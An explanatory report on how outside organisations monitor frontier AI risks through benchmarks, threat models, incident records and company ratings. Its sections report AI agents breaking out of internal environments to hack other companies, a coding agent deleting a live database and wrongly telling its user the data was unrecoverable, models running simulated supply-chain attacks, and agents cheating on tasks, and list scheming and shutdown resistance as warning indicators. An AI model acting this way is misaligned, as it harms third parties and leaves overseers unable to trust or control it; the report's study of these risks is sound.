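# Public monitoring of frontier AI risks with benchmarks, threat models and real-world incidents

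## What public risk monitoring is and why it needs three kinds of evidence

In public monitoring of frontier AI risk, organisations outside the companies that build frontier models repeatedly assess those models and make the results public. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes as new models are released. Monitors concentrate on severe risks: help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

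Monitors draw on benchmarks, threat models and incidents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions that testers score the same way for every model. A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, the steps that would lead to it, and the obstacles to it. An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

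A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries to get its best performance, while its propensity is what it tends to do without being pushed. A safeguard is any measure, such as refusal training or an input filter, that stops a capability from causing harm. A very capable model may still be hard to misuse if its safeguards work.

### Safety reports, one-off tests and company ratings

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a safety report, called a "system card" or "model card", with results from its own tests and some account of how it trained the model. These reports contain information that outsiders could not get, because the developer has the unrestricted model, the training history and the usage logs. But the developer also picks the tests, decides how hard to push the model and chooses what to leave out, and other developers may choose differently.

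An outside test before release is independent of the developer, but it doesn't make results comparable over time. If a specialist team tests one model for one company with tasks written for the occasion, its findings may help decide whether to release that model, but they can't be compared with last year's. Much of monitoring therefore consists of repeating the same tests. In *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform in China, says it built the platform because developers' self-assessments "lack standardization and independent verification" and ad hoc outside evaluations do not track change over time.

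Ratings of company policy are easier to mistake for monitoring of models, because the raters are also independent and repeat their assessments regularly. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute's staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026, added survey answers from the five companies that replied, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, choosing their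 own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six. Anthropic scored highest with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Most of the indicators concern a company's conduct, such as whether it runs controlled trials to test if its models help people do harm, protects whistleblowers, and has signed the EU's code of practice. Only four of the 37 are benchmark scores, which the institute takes from benchmarks that other groups maintain. All four are in the current-harms domain, so they can account for at most a sixth of a company's overall grade.

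A company therefore earns credit for testing thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, whatever the results. Anthropic has the best grade even though, according to the Index's introduction, its Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. Mistral's last place among the nine companies doesn't mean that its models are the most dangerous, since a weak model may pose less risk than a strong one even if the company behind it is less careful.

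The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a deeper limit. Its staff cannot verify what companies claim and have to assume that official reports are true. They also find it hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. The grades help readers judge whether a developer would handle a dangerous model well, but somebody else has to find out whether the developer has such a model.

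### Who monitors now

Government institutes have some of the longest test records. The UK's AI Security Institute began work in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 leading models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Even the Trends Report gives only a selection of aggregated results.

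METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tests models itself and also assesses companies using information they do not publish. Concordia AI's platform condenses test results into published risk indices and covers models from 15 developers.

Businesses have started to publish trackers too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports in late 2026, and the company keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, Gray Swan estimated a 5.7% chance that a single attack would break the safeguards against chemical-weapons requests. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the estimate was 1.4%, about a quarter as high. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given the two developers the same overall grade that summer. Both results can be right, because the institute was grading companies and Gray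 Swan was testing models that did not yet exist in June, but a reader could not have inferred the difference between the models from the grades alone.

Incident databases are part of public risk monitoring, although the people who run them do no testing. The best-known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends*, which takes its figures from the AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field.

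### Where each kind of evidence runs out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to an agreed account of how much is known about these risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because models improve from month to month while evidence about their effects on society takes far longer to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to the risks.

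Results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". For example, in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time about two years later. That is good evidence of a large rise in capability, but it does not show whether any company lost data as a result.

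Test scores can also overstate or understate what a model can do. Most cyber evaluations test isolated skills instead of a whole attack, and success at one level may not carry over to the next. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Outside groups, meanwhile, have reportedly drawn stronger cyber performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured, simply by giving the models better supporting software. Some harms don't show up in the scores at all. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

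Careful testers note alongside their results that a test score may not reflect real-world risk. The AI Security Institute found ways to override the safeguards of every system it tested, but it adds that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The institute also warns that even a perfect score on RepliBench, its benchmark for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, would not necessarily mean that the model could do so in practice or would ever try.

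A threat model fills that gap by describing the route from a capability to a victim. Its weakness is that anyone can write one. Adding detail makes the story more convincing, even though each extra step that has to succeed makes the outcome less likely. A threat model also cannot show whether the events it describes have begun. The best protection is to state in advance what would prove it wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur.

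Incidents are the only direct evidence of harm, but incident records arrive late and are incomplete. Recorded incidents rose 55% in one year, from 233 to 362, but RockCyber points out that the database counts damage to reputations and rights alongside safety failures, so the total does not track any single risk. The total is also an undercount, because an event is recorded only after somebody has noticed it, connected it with AI and reported it. Incident records are even less useful for judging the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. The count of major AI-enabled terrorist attacks will stay at zero until the first one happens, whether the danger beforehand is rising or falling.

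Benchmarks, threat models and incident reports are worth combining because they go wrong in different ways. Inflated benchmark scores do not make criminals more successful, and gaps in incident reporting do not lower a model's scores. When a measured capability rises, a threat model plausibly links it to a particular harm, and incidents of that kind start to appear, it is hard to attribute all of this to measurement error. When the three disagree, there is usually something worth checking. This is a reason to consider the evidence together, but whether anyone can responsibly turn it into a single numerical estimate is a separate and disputed question.

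Combining the three kinds of evidence does not close every gap that Bengio and colleagues identify. They stress "information asymmetries", in which developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of it to themselves. All three kinds of public evidence can therefore miss a problem that only the developer has seen. Among other things, Bengio and colleagues say that researchers still need ways to measure how severe and how common the emerging risks are and when they will arrive, evidence on how far safeguards reduce them in real conditions, and better data on how people use the models. They judge the evidence to be robust now for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but still based on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities.

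### A worked example: test networks and ransomware

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken through in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

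What does this mean for, say, a ransomware group of middling skill? These are criminals who steal or lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Suppose that this group can rent malicious software and negotiate a ransom but cannot, on its own, get through a well-maintained network. A simple threat model has five steps:

1. The group obtains a capable model that will cooperate.
2. It gains a first foothold in the victim's network.
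3. It spreads from there until it controls the systems that matter.
4. It avoids detection for long enough to finish.
5. It takes or encrypts the data and collects the money.

Zero Energy is strong evidence about step 3, where this group used to need an expert. It is weaker evidence about step 2, because a setup error gave the model a head start. It provides almost no evidence about steps 1 and 4, because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the simulated network. This suggests that skill is no longer the main obstacle for anyone who can get an unrestricted model of this strength, and that the remaining protection comes from safeguards and defenders. A monitor should now watch safeguards and defenders most closely, along with the progress of open-weight models, which attackers can download and run without any developer's oversight.

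More ransomware would not by itself confirm the concern. Bengio and colleagues cite an industry figure showing an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in a single year, but judge that AI's contribution to the growth in data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection can also raise the number of recorded attacks. An intrusion into a well-defended company would be much stronger evidence if investigators recovered logs showing that a model had chosen and carried out the steps for people with no record of doing such work themselves. A run of cases in which known low-skill groups suddenly reached harder targets would also count, even without logs. In November 2025 one developer reported a partial precedent, in which an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion and humans stepped in only at critical decision points.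 That case would be evidence for this threat model only if it also showed that the humans could not have done the work unaided.

Evidence against the concern takes longer to gather. A few months with few incidents would be weak evidence while safeguards keep the strongest models from criminals. If criminal groups were known to have had models this strong for a year, attacks were well reported, and the groups' victims were still small, poorly defended organisations, then the threat model would be wrong somewhere, most likely at step 4. Records of failed attempts would help locate the error, which is one reason to collect near misses.

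The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result without waiting for any of this. It said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That seems right, because networks take a long time to repair and little is lost if the warning proves premature. However, the result would not justify announcing that such attacks are under way.

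Meanwhile, the most striking real intrusions of 2026 involved no criminals. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These events are good evidence that models can break into real systems, which is one of the claims the ransomware account depends on. They tell us very little about whether criminals can get hold of such a model, because the developers were running these agents themselves. Intrusions like these need a different threat model, one that begins inside the developer's own test environment and has no human attacker.

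## Choosing the risks to track and writing threat models

The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents fit badly into a list of risks built around criminals and terrorists. A monitor has to decide in advance which dangers to look for and who or what might cause them, and this limits what it can notice later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) outlines a standard process in which risks are identified before they are analysed, evaluated and mitigated, so a risk left out at the start gets no attention in the later steps.

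### Narrow and wide lists

The platform behind *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has much the same list, except that it groups chemistry with biology and tracks "autonomy skills". Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. Deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research could all go under loss of control, so the only new areas are persuasion and collusion.

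The main argument for a narrow list is that every area needs its own tests, specialists who can judge the answers, and a fresh run for each new model. When the Shanghai laboratory updated its report in February 2026, it covered five of its seven areas and left the other two as they were. Some risks also can't be measured by testing one model, which is why the laboratory gave collusion no rating.

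However, persuasion was the only area where the laboratory clearly placed most models past its early-warning line in July 2025, and a monitor using the four-item list would not have reported on it.

Severity alone is too broad a criterion for choosing which risks to track. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example document for developers, covers any large-scale harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society that a developer could reasonably foresee, which would include nearly every area anyone has proposed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that nine of twelve companies monitor between two and four areas, mostly without saying why they left others out. OpenAI and Meta do publish criteria, including that a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that AI adds a danger that was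 not there before.

The "measurable" criterion needs particular care because it excludes any risk that nobody has built a test for yet. Cohere, for example, leaves out autonomy and self-replication because it considers research on them immature and often lacking clear threat models. That is a fair reason not to publish a score, but a monitor can still write a threat model and collect incidents. The best use of limited staff seems to be to test a small core of risks at every release and keep a watch list of others without scores, provided that the monitor publishes its reason for each exclusion.

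### Writing a threat model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends starting from a broad catastrophe and narrowing it to specific outcomes that a model could help an adversary cause (*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025). One of the outcomes in Meta's framework is economic damage from long-form fraud, in which a criminal builds a victim's trust over weeks before asking for money. It is a convenient example because describing it in detail is not dangerous.

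The writer of a threat model first describes what the actor has and lacks. For example, a fraud gang might have bank accounts and a supply of phone numbers, but only five people who can hold a convincing conversation in the victims' language. The writer then describes the target just as precisely. "The public" is too vague to investigate, but "people with savings who will reply to a stranger" is specific enough. Meta does this well in a different scenario, where the target is a company network that is fully patched and uses multi-factor authentication. Zero Energy was close to the right test for that target, while "The Last Ones" was the wrong one because its network was weakly defended.

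The threat model then lists the steps in the order in which they have to succeed. The gang must find people, keep each of them talking for weeks, present a false investment, receive the payment, and move the money before a bank reacts. AI would mostly help with the weeks of conversation, because a model can keep up far more conversations at once than five people can. It would help much less with moving the money. Unless the threat model separates the steps this way, it is easy to treat a rise in any related test score as a rise in the threat.

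Of the twelve companies, only xAI publishes a causal model of this kind, according to Stelling and colleagues. The model divides the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps and identifies the critical ones. For such weapons, the public version of a monitor's threat model should give no more detail than the kind of expertise each step requires, because a detailed account could help an attacker.

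After the steps, the writer lists the existing defences, such as a bank's checks on unusual payments, a platform's removal of fake accounts and the model's own refusals. These defences can weaken, and attackers can become more skilled, even if the model doesn't change. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking such changes outside their models, so an independent monitor could add a good deal by tracking them.

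A threat model needs a unit for measuring harm and a threshold for how much harm counts. For the unit, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests economic damage for cyber risks and casualties for biological ones. xAI sets its threshold for attacks with weapons of mass destruction or on critical infrastructure at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack on a power grid that cost $20 billion would far exceed xAI's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

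The last element is an observation that would show the threat growing. The writer should choose it before any evidence arrives. For the fraud gang, it could be seized chat logs in which a model ran the conversations, or a sharp rise in the number of victims per gang member. Total fraud losses would be a poor choice because, like counts of ransomware attacks, they also rise when reporting improves. Some monitors also assign a probability to each step, which creates other problems.

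### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have built a grading system from threat models. Their framework covers where and with what resources a model would operate (the deployment environment), who or what would cause the harm (the threat source), and what the model would have to be able to do (the enabling capability). The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, gives a threat source for each of four broad kinds of risk. Misuse comes from a malicious outsider, loss of control from the model's own tendency to undermine human control, accidents from operators' errors or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it.

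For cyber offence, the environments range from a criminal's anonymous servers to a state's isolated machines with a private store of undisclosed vulnerabilities. The threat sources include attackers who automate to reach more victims cheaply, experts who use agents to break into one hardened target, and states that run large campaigns. The capabilities are security knowledge plus general skill at coding, reasoning and using tools.

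Shanghai AI Lab then specifies the combination again for each test. In its basic hacking exercises, where a model must find a hidden string on a server, the assumed attacker has partial knowledge and wants to exploit known weaknesses faster. A high score is therefore evidence about what that kind of attacker could do, but little evidence about what a state could do.

The idea of a yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed it as an early warning before a red line. Models below it would need only basic testing. In the July 2025 report, a red line is an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to one. The lines divide models into three zones:

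- Green: routine deployment with continuous monitoring.
- Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- Red: suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk has come down.

The laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025 and put none in the red zone. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

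| Risk area | Rating in July 2025 | Change in version 1.5 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green | 17 harder attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Newer models, and a training method that makes models harder to persuade |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Tests of models trained on slightly flawed data |
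| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Tests of agents that build up their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A scenario in which the model faces termination |
| Collusion | Not rated | None |

The biological and chemical row shows how the lack of a detailed threat model limits the conclusions a laboratory can draw from test scores. The laboratory had scores, but said it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment before it could claim more.

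It is hard to establish whether later models have crossed the lines. The overview table of July 2025 had a zone for every experiment except collusion, but the corresponding table in version 1.5 has no zones. Liu and colleagues report that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much more persuasive than earlier ones. They also report that agents still failed at hacking tasks that needed long planning. In August 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, carried the headline that risk indices had risen severalfold "as multiple models cross key threshold". The headline doesn't identify the threshold, so it doesn't prove that any model crossed a yellow or red line.

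The green rating is out of date, at least for cyber offence. The OpenAI models that broke through Zero Energy did what the laboratory describes in its scenario of a hardened, high-value target. Anyone applying the laboratory's method today would have good grounds for a yellow rating. A red rating would need more evidence, because the outcome also depends on who has the model and what defenders do.

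A public monitor can't suspend a release, so it has less use for the prescribed responses than a developer does. It still benefits from setting its thresholds in advance, because that makes an unwelcome result harder to play down.

### What developers' frameworks leave undefined

A new monitor might hope to adopt developers' own lists of risks and thresholds. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, examined what twelve companies committed to in the safety frameworks they published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It scored each company on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

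A criterion scores 0% if the company never mentions it, 50% if the company has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if nothing is missing, with further grades in between. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so a lack of known methods can't explain many of the low scores.

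Two results matter most for choosing risks. Nine companies scored zero on finding previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk is tolerable, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. For instance, xAI and OpenAI state how many deaths or how much damage would make an event unacceptable, but not what probability of such an event they would accept.

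This leaves the companies' capability thresholds without a basis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that to help decide which capabilities should trigger action. A comparison in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that frameworks often do not state why a threshold is set where it is or how a test result translates into severity and likelihood.

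Companies can also change their thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated AI research was once a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the pace of 2020–2024. The next version kept the acceleration but dropped the number and the dates. A monitor that had adopted the company's definition would have lost its standard for measuring progress, so a monitor should write its own definition and keep the old versions.

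Like the grades in the AI Safety Index, the SaferAI scores depend on what companies choose to publish. They show whether a process exists but not whether it works well. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, as the study discloses. The frameworks also change quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had scored and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The near-zero scores on unknown risks are the most robust finding, since no plausible change in the weights would alter them.

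### Indicators and warnings for loss of control

A threat model that starts with an actor is hard to apply to loss of control, because there may be no human who wants the harm. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Their employer, an American think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology, developed their version of the method through four closed meetings with experts, follow-up interviews and two crisis simulations.

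The method separates indicators from indications. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has occurred. There are seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulating vulnerable people or other AI systems
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
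- competently pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake
- a gradual drift away from safe behaviour

Warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 3 includes repeated patterns across deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control no longer work.

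Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found indications of all seven behaviours but took no position on the current level. Even their leading case is hard to place. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. The incident was isolated, which suggests level 2. Yet the researchers link it to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and the conditions for level 4 include concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in one case. The scheme leaves unclear whether a case must meet all of a level's conditions or only some.

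The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is also hard to assign to a level. The agents started in an internal environment, which suggests level 1, but the victim was a real company. The indicators are also broad enough to include ordinary defects. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from AI assistants as a sign of mistaken goals, and a monitor that did the same could raise its warning level over routine bugs. The separation of indicators from indications is well worth adopting, but the levels need stricter rules for two analysts to reliably choose the same one.

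### Searching for risks outside the list

A fixed list of risks makes results comparable, but testers mostly find what they set out to find. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that "unknown unknowns" dominate in loss of control, where future capabilities may cause harm in ways nobody has foreseen. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI called its risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to add new ones, but the version that SaferAI scored no longer included that commitment.

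The usual proposals are to review new research regularly and to do open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a predefined category. The findings should then go into the threat models, but none of the twelve companies commits to this. A few companies also mention asking their own staff. NVIDIA interviews engineering teams about early signs of risk, and xAI says it may survey employees about coming developments. Outside monitors can't do that directly, but they can interview researchers, security staff and incident responders.

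Another method is to pair every threat source with every risk area, including those that a list normally keeps apart. The Shanghai laboratory's cyber analysis lists malicious people as the only source of attacks, and its loss-of-control tests concentrate on deception, replication and AI research. Neither covers agents that break into another company without being asked to. Pairing the framework's four threat sources with its seven risk areas gives 28 combinations. One of them is "cyber offence, caused by the model's own propensity", which somebody could have written down well before July 2026.

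Searching widely produces many speculative candidates, each with a vivid story. A monitor can keep the number manageable by setting a rule for when a candidate moves off the watch list and becomes a tracked risk. For example, it could require a written threat model plus either a repeatable test or a documented incident. It should also record which candidates it rejects and why, and file incidents that fit no category separately instead of forcing them into the nearest one. If many of these incidents accumulate, the categories need revising.

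## Testing each new model so that results can be compared over time

To find out whether a capability identified in a threat model is growing, a monitor has to give every new model the same tests under the same conditions. The monitor also has to describe those conditions well enough for someone else to repeat the tests a year later.

### Deciding the procedure in advance

Capability, propensity and safeguards need separate tests because each calls for a different set-up. To measure cyber capability, testers turn the safeguards off and help the model do its best, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) did with Zero Energy. To measure propensity, they give the model a chance to misbehave without pushing it to. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source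 projects. To measure safeguards, testers leave them on and attack them, as Gray Swan does. Mixing these tests makes results hard to interpret, because a model that refuses to take part in a capability test scores zero however skilled it is.

Charts should also state which direction is worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that researchers have traditionally celebrated the highest scorer on a benchmark as the state of the art, whereas safety benchmarks are meant to reduce risk. On a test of hacking skill, for example, a higher score indicates greater risk.

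Testers next decide on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing time they use to bring out a model's full capability. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Besides a question, an agent needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a workable routine for testing a new model. The testers first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run each task in a separate, larger test set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Keeping the sets separate prevents the testers from tuning the scaffold to the tasks that determine the result. Software and human reviewers look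 for reward hacking, in which a model gets the points without doing the task as intended, and the testers check that the model had a large enough computing budget. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR picks the scaffold that suits each model. This gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but the result then depends partly on the testers' ingenuity. A monitor with enough money should publish two scores for each model, one with a basic scaffold that stays the same across models and one with the best scaffold it could find.

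It also needs a published rule for when to test. The obvious time is when a new frontier model is released, but a change to a model's safeguards or tools is also a good reason to test again. METR says that its coverage is incomplete, and its list of recent models without a time horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Without a rule, readers can't tell whether a missing model was unimportant, hard to test or still waiting to be tested.

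Each published score should come with a short record:

- the exact model version, whether it was a pre-release version, and the test dates
- which safeguards were on
- the scaffold, tools, prompts and limits on time and computing
- the version of the benchmark and any items left out
- how many runs started, finished and succeeded, and how the testers graded them

The last item matters because a few runs can look more conclusive than they are. A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs could still have a true success rate as low as about 74%, going by a standard 95% confidence interval. That interval covers only chance variation between runs. If all 12 runs attack the same simulated network, they don't show how results vary from one network to another, and more runs on that network won't either.

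### Scores for single models and trends across many

Gray Swan's tracker is useful for looking up a particular model. The company writes its own benchmarks, runs new releases on them and publishes one report per model. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards each cover 54 models. Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The two Gemini models have the same developer and their reports are dated six days apart, so knowing who made a model would have been a poor way to predict its cheating rate.

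The report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and the one on Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so a fair comparison has to use only the benchmarks they share.

The safeguard rates that Gray Swan publishes are for a single attempt, and the chance of getting through at least once rises quickly with repeated attempts. At the chemical-weapons rates of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 13% chance of getting through at least once with the first model and a 44% chance with the second. With 100 attempts, the chances would be roughly 76% and nearly 100%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn and developers can block accounts, but a rate of 1.4% still doesn't mean the safeguards stop 98.6% of attackers.

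The attacks come from public competitions with prizes, in which participants try to break models without knowing which ones they are facing. Gray Swan has held 19 since September 2024, covering 147 models. In the November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are comparable because the same crowd attacked both models in the same fortnight. Comparisons between competitions are riskier because results depend heavily on who takes part. In one set of the company's figures, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke anything.

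A fixed set of attacks keeps results comparable over time, but developers can train their models to resist attacks that are already known. Using the fixed set together with new competitions is better than using either alone, because the competitions show whether the fixed set has become too easy to defend against.

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report is instead for readers who want to know how fast the whole field is moving. AISI says it does not intend the report as a comparison of specific models or developers. The report covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. Testers normally ran each task ten times per model, and the charts show the best result so far. In late 2023 the leading models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time, and by mid-2025 they completed them more than 40% of the time. Because a best-so-far line can't fall, it hides weaker releases, and a lucky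 result stays on it until another model scores higher.

Human baselines help keep such a series meaningful as models change. AISI's private biology set has over 280 open-ended questions, on which experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. By 2025 the best models were up to 60% better than the experts, a score of about 61%. Both figures are worth publishing because the comparison with experts helps readers interpret the score, while the raw score shows how much room the test has left to measure improvement.

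AISI also measured safeguards by how much effort attackers needed to break them, instead of how often attacks succeeded. It found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. Measuring effort is more relevant to the threat-model question of who would have the resources to carry out an attack, but the measurement is harder to repeat because the experts improve with practice.

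### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure, called the 50% time horizon, to give benchmark results a real-world meaning.

The first step is to time people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times on each task. The model then attempts the same tasks and either passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. METR (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

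p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, it should complete a four-hour task 67% of the time, an eight-hour task 50% of the time and a 16-hour task 33% of the time. Its 80% horizon would be only two hours. The 80% horizon is more useful to readers who need reliable performance, and it is often a small fraction of the 50% horizon.

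Many of the roughly 230 tasks are variations on one another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR gets a confidence interval by repeatedly redrawing families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve each time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. It does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, since models usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

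Outside checks suggest that the trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

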